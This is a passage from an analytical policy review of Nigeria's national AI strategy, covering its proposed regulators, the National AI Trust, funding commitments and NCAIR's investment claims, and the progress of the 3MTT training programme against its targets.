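- **HB 1810**, introduced in the House of Representatives in October 2024, combines four proposals, including a National AI Regulatory Authority and an institute for AI and robotics studies.
- **HB 2567**, introduced in the House in October 2025, would set rules for the ethical development, deployment and governance of AI.

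The full texts of these bills are not public, so it is hard to tell whether any would require an ethics assessment or make the regulator independent. SB 731 and HB 1810 would each create a central AI body, and the Assembly would presumably have to choose one or combine them.

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would make NITDA the regulator. According to IAPP, NITDA could audit companies, suspend AI systems that pose imminent risks and impose fines of up to ₦10 million (about $7,300) or 2% of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria. These powers would provide the enforcement that the draft's principles lack. But NITDA belongs to the Ministry and also promotes the technology industry, so it would not be the independent regulator that the strategy describes.

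### The National AI Trust

The government has also approved a National AI Trust, which was not in the August 2024 draft. It would have ten AI experts and the communications and science ministers as members, according to the OECD entry *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025). Its job is to raise money for AI, guide its development and oversee it. These roles could conflict, because a body that has persuaded investors to back a project has a reason to overlook the project's faults.

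Sources date the Trust differently because they refer to different steps. Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria* records that the Ministry announced the federal cabinet's approval on 4 February 2025 and that Tijani unveiled the vision for the Trust on 12 June 2026. The OECD entry lists the Trust as active from 2025, but its design remained undecided for much longer. Warwick Business School hosted a two-day meeting in London, one of three that Nigeria planned, to discuss how the Trust should work. According to the school, the Trust will be separate from the government, and Tijani hoped it would outlast the current administration. With two ministers among its twelve members, its independence would depend on who appoints the experts and who pays for its work.

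### Military and intelligence uses

The August 2024 draft contains no rules for military or intelligence uses of AI. The closest it comes is a one-sentence warning in an appendix that insecurity could increase bias in algorithms used for security purposes. Neither the OECD entry nor Buza and Taha's summary mentions such uses in the September 2025 text. Whitehead reported in *Nigeria to Use AI in Intelligence Overhaul* (November 2026) that the government planned to expand AI and drones in national intelligence work, with human checks on what the AI produces.

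## Funding, training and the 3MTT programme

In the August 2024 draft, FMCIDE calls the lack of funding a "critical weakness" of Nigerian AI. Citing the World Bank, it says the country spends about 0.2% of GDP on research and development, compared with a world average of 2.2%. Based on the draft's GDP figure of $477 billion, Nigeria spends a little under $1 billion a year and would need to spend about $9.5 billion more to match the average. Private money is also scarce, with Nigerian AI startups attracting less venture capital than those in Kenya and South Africa. About 80% of the investment in the country's technology hubs comes from abroad.

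The draft's main remedy is a National AI Research and Development Fund, which would pay for research and help attract talent from around the world. The Ministry does not specify the fund's size, where the money would come from or who would run it. It also rates a funding shortfall as only moderately likely, which is hard to reconcile with calling funding a critical weakness.

If money ran short, the Ministry would seek more public and private funding, prioritise cost-effective measures and try public-private partnerships. Partnerships work best for projects that earn revenue, such as data centres. Basic university research rarely earns revenue, so it would probably still depend on the government or donors. The draft's page on funding was blank, so readers could not tell which measures the Ministry would protect from cuts.

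### What the government and donors have committed

The fullest list of later funding is in the two-year review by NCAIR (2026). These are the main sums for research, startups and coordination, with naira converted at the rate NCAIR uses for Google's grant:

| Commitment | Amount | Source of the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPods | Over ₦30 billion ($21 million) | Public | University centres that turn research into products |
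| Research clusters | ₦12 billion ($8.4 million) | Public | Research on the digital economy |
| AI Scaling Hub | $7.5 million | Government and Gates Foundation; shares not given | Help proven AI projects grow |
| Google.org grants | ₦3 billion ($2.1 million) | Corporate philanthropy | AI skills and online safety |
| Nigeria AI Collective | $1.5 million | Luminate | Coordination, research and training |
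| AI startup fund | ₦100 million ($70,000) | Government and Google; shares not given | Support for ten startups |

The two largest sums are public and total about $29 million over an unstated number of years, but neither is only for AI. NCAIR lists no line for AI in the federal budget and does not mention the research fund from the draft. The government has funded some AI research directly through grants to 45 researchers and startups, but the Ministry had already cited those grants in the draft.

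The startup fund averages about $7,000 per company. Google added cloud credits worth up to $3.5 million, roughly 50 times the cash. The startups can spend the credits only on Google's services. The credits could be very useful, since a young AI company may well need computing more than anything else, and they also give Google ten potential customers.

Most of these sums are pledges. According to NCAIR, Luminate "provided" its $1.5 million, but Google.org "committed" its money and the government "announced" the research clusters. NCAIR does not report how much anyone has spent.

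### The $1.85 billion figure

NCAIR's headline figure is much larger, at over $1.85 billion in AI-related investment commitments in two years. More than $1.6 billion of this, about 86%, is for data centres, and most of the rest is venture capital. The public money for UniPods and research clusters would be less than 2% of the total.

The data centre figure is hard to check. NCAIR counts seven new centres but gives costs for only three, those of Equinix, Kasi Cloud and MTN, which total $507 million. That leaves about $1.1 billion without a named project. MTN had finished only part of its centre, so some of the $507 million may still be unspent. Data centres serve banks, phone companies and ordinary websites as well as AI, so counting their full cost as AI investment overstates the amount invested in AI.

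The review's dashboard labels the $1.85 billion in commitments "Total AI Investment", which makes it sound as if the money has already been invested. The preface is worded more carefully, and neither it nor Tijani's message attributes every project to the strategy. Investors had good reasons apart from the strategy to build in a country of over 200 million people.

### The Nigeria AI Collective

Luminate, which had also supported the workshop, paid for the launch of the Nigeria AI Collective, with further support from the Ford Foundation and the AI Collaborative. The Policy Innovation Centre coordinates the Collective. Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development carry out much of its work. When the Collective launched in April 2025, Nairametrics reported plans for volunteer "champions" from industry to lead networks in sectors such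 as health, farming and telecoms.

So far, the Collective has mostly shared information and trained people. NCAIR lists a public online repository of Nigerian AI projects, a survey of 500 people's views on AI, a health webinar with 220 participants and workshops for more than 120 journalists and lecturers. This is a reasonable amount of activity for $1.5 million, but it does not substitute for work by the ministries and agencies that would have to adopt AI.

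A few organisations appear repeatedly in this funding. Data Science Nigeria and Lagos Business School helped produce the draft, and both now work for the Collective. Lagos Business School also runs the AI Scaling Hub, and Data Science Nigeria delivers a Google-funded training programme. Data Science Nigeria's head, Olubayo Adekanmbi, wrote the preface to NCAIR's review and led its content. These may be the most capable organisations available, but their overlapping roles mean that the people describing the strategy's progress are partly describing their own work.

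### Strong on projects, weak on budgets

In an outside assessment, *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Shehu and Onunwa (2025) reached a similar view of the funding. They compared 20 African countries on twelve criteria, including budgets, laws, monitoring and whether projects were under way. They found Nigeria's AI policy strong on participation and implementation but lacking dedicated funding and a basis in law.

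Nigeria scored 18 out of 24, tying with Senegal for sixth place, according to Techeconomy. The total is a weak measure of funding because budgets are only one of the twelve criteria. Egypt shares first place with 20 points, although Shehu and Onunwa criticise its plan for having no clear budget lines.

The comparison with Ethiopia and Kenya is more useful. Ethiopia's 2025 federal budget gave its AI institute about $7.7 million, 42% more than the year before. This is slightly less than Nigeria promised its research clusters, but an institute with a regular budget can hire permanent staff and plan ahead. Kenya committed about $1.1 billion to its strategy up to 2030, mostly for infrastructure, but like Nigeria, it still has to spend the money.

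*Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (Ozibo, 2025) summarises the report as showing that Nigeria leads West Africa in AI investment but has a major funding shortfall. Both can be true if the investment is private and the shortfall is in public funding.

The report is a broad survey by Column Content, a private company whose chief executive is Shehu, according to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*. Some of its links for Egypt carry a ChatGPT tag, so the researchers apparently used the chatbot to find sources. I would not rely much on a one-point difference between countries, but the finding about Nigeria's budget fits NCAIR's list.

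### The government's answer

In November 2026, Jeremiah quoted the minister, Tijani, as saying that government can reform and invest in foundations, but "it is businesses that will build the growth". Tijani pointed to a $2 billion, 90,000-kilometre fibre-optic network and said the government was setting up shared computing for researchers. A new cloud policy aims to attract $750 million in private investment within 24 months, according to ThisDay's *FG Canvasses Increased Investment in AI to Drive Digital Economy* (2026).

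This is a good argument for data centres, whose owners can charge customers, and the fibre network shows that the government is willing to back large projects. The argument is weaker for research and basic training, because a company that pays to train a programmer may lose that person to a competitor, and one that funds basic research can seldom keep all the benefits. The National AI Trust could raise money for such work, but it would need donors who do not expect a profit.

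### How 3MTT works

The government's largest training effort is Three Million Technical Talent (3MTT), which it launched in 2023 to train three million Nigerians in four years. Its subjects include AI, data science, software engineering and cybersecurity.

3MTT trains people who register in numbered cohorts. About 1.87 million people had registered by August 2026, roughly 15 for every person trained, but NCAIR does not explain how the programme chooses among them. Selection matters because a programme that picks people who already have a laptop and some coding experience will have better results than one that takes beginners, even if it teaches its trainees less.

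Private companies and training organisations teach in all 36 states. Nnamani's *FG opens applications for N4bn 3MTT fund* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government invited more organisations and individual experts to join them. Partners are providing about ₦4 billion for "verified outcomes" in the fifth and sixth cohorts, according to YNaija's *Federal Ministry Opens 3MTT Delivery Network, with N4 Billion in Partner Funding* (2026). Whether these outcomes are certificates or jobs matters a lot. Paying for outcomes gives trainers a reason to help people finish, but also to avoid applicants who might struggle.

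The Airtel Africa Foundation also committed ₦1 billion, and the European Union pledged €45 million towards digital skills. Even if all the EU money went to 3MTT, that would be about €16 for each person the programme still has to train.

3MTT relies for placements on the Nigeria Jubilee Fellows Programme, a paid internship scheme that the EU and the United Nations Development Programme fund. NCAIR reports that over 3,000 3MTT fellows, about 2% of those trained, have had internships this way. It also reports that the two programmes "linked" more than 15,000 graduates to job opportunities, which could mean that they got jobs or only introductions. One of the two sources on NCAIR's page is a newspaper article whose web address refers to 15,000 jobs that the government "eyes", so the number may have started as a target.

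### Is 3MTT on course?

By April 2026, 3MTT had trained over 135,000 people, or 4.5% of its three million target, with about a year and a half of its four-year schedule left. At its average pace so far, it would need more than 50 years to reach the target. The latest figure does not show the programme speeding up, though it could, since new schemes usually start small. In August 2026 a government speech put the number at more than 125,000, lower than in April. The speechwriter may have used an old figure, or officials may count trainees in different ways.

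NCAIR nevertheless describes 3MTT as "on course" because another 1.8 million people are in the pipeline. That number is close to the 1.87 million registrations, so the pipeline is probably mostly people who have registered. Even if they all completed the training, the total would be about 1.9 million, less than two-thirds of the target.

All these figures come from the government. An independent survey could show how many trainees finish their courses. It could also compare the share of trainees in related jobs a year later with the share among similar applicants who did not get a place. Without that comparison, 3MTT could be credited with jobs its graduates would have found anyway.

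NCAIR claims that AI skills initiatives have reached over 700,000 Nigerians, including 350,000 through a Microsoft partnership that has issued 43,000 certifications. But the figures it gives for individual programmes add up to only about 536,000, and some people may have attended more than one programme.

### AI skills for 70% of young workers

The draft also sets a second, much larger target, to give AI-related skills to at least 70% of Nigeria's workforce aged 16 to 35 and thereby cut unemployment by five percentage points. Half of those trained would be women. The September 2025 text keeps this target.

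The draft does not include a headcount for this, but its population figures allow a rough estimate. Nigeria has over 200 million people, of whom about 70% are under 30 and 42% are under 15, so around 56 million are between 15 and 29. Leaving out the 15-year-olds and adding those aged 30 to 35 gives perhaps 60 million, and 70% of that is 42 million.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Trained by 3MTT by April 2026 | 135,000 |
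| 3MTT target | 3 million |
| Nigerian jobs needing digital skills by 2030, as forecast in the draft | 28 million |
| Young people in the 70% target | About 42 million |

The target is therefore about 14 times 3MTT's and over 300 times what 3MTT had achieved by April 2026. "Workforce" might cover only young people who have or want a job, but even if that halved the target, Nigeria would still need to train 21 million people.

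Reaching 70% of young people would also mean reaching more than nine in ten of those who can read, since the draft gives a youth literacy rate of 75%. Many schools and universities lack the equipment and teachers for AI courses, although the universities regulator has since approved an undergraduate degree in AI.

The draft does not define "AI-related skill". If using a chatbot counts, Nigeria may already be close to the target, since 88% of Nigerian adults in a Google and Ipsos survey cited by NCAIR said they had used one. If the term means building AI systems, 42 million people is far more than any economy could employ.

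The draft also sets an unemployment target without giving a starting rate or explaining how the training would create jobs. Training reduces unemployment most when employers have vacancies they cannot fill. Otherwise, a trained applicant may get a job that would have gone to someone else, leaving unemployment unchanged.

### Keeping talent and attracting it

Some of the people Nigeria trains will leave. The draft warns that "japa", a Yoruba word Nigerians use for emigrating in search of a better life, is worsening the AI talent shortage by taking skilled workers abroad. Its main figures are for Britain, where 474 Nigerian technology workers moved on a visa for exceptional talent between 2014 and 2021. In 2021, Nigerians made up 11.3% of applicants worldwide, the third-highest share.

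An average of about 60 people a year receive the visa, a tiny number compared with 3MTT's intake, but it is only one route to one country. It goes to experienced specialists who could train others or start companies, so Nigeria could lose many of its best AI researchers even if few people leave overall.

In response, the draft proposes a Nigerian AI Talent Transfer Program, which would offer incentives and support to international experts who come to work in Nigeria. The program has no budget or target number, and NCAIR's review does not list it among the achievements of the first two years. It would also be expensive, because foreign experts would probably want salaries in dollars, which the naira's sharp fall had made much more costly.

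The programme does little for Nigerians who are thinking of leaving. An engineer in Lagos who sees a foreign colleague earn several times as much for the same work may be even more tempted to leave. Research grants, reliable computing and better university pay would help both groups and give foreign experts a stronger team to join.

The Ministry presents brain drain as a threat, but wants 3MTT to make Nigeria a "net exporter" of technology talent. These positions conflict if exporting talent means that people move abroad, but not if they stay in Nigeria and work remotely for foreign clients, which brings in foreign currency and keeps their skills in the country.

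At the launch of the Nigeria AI Collective, Adekanmbi announced Diaspora Connect, a platform for Nigerians abroad to take part in AI development at home. A researcher in London could use it to supervise a student in Kano without giving up a job or moving a family. This would be much cheaper than paying foreign experts to relocate.
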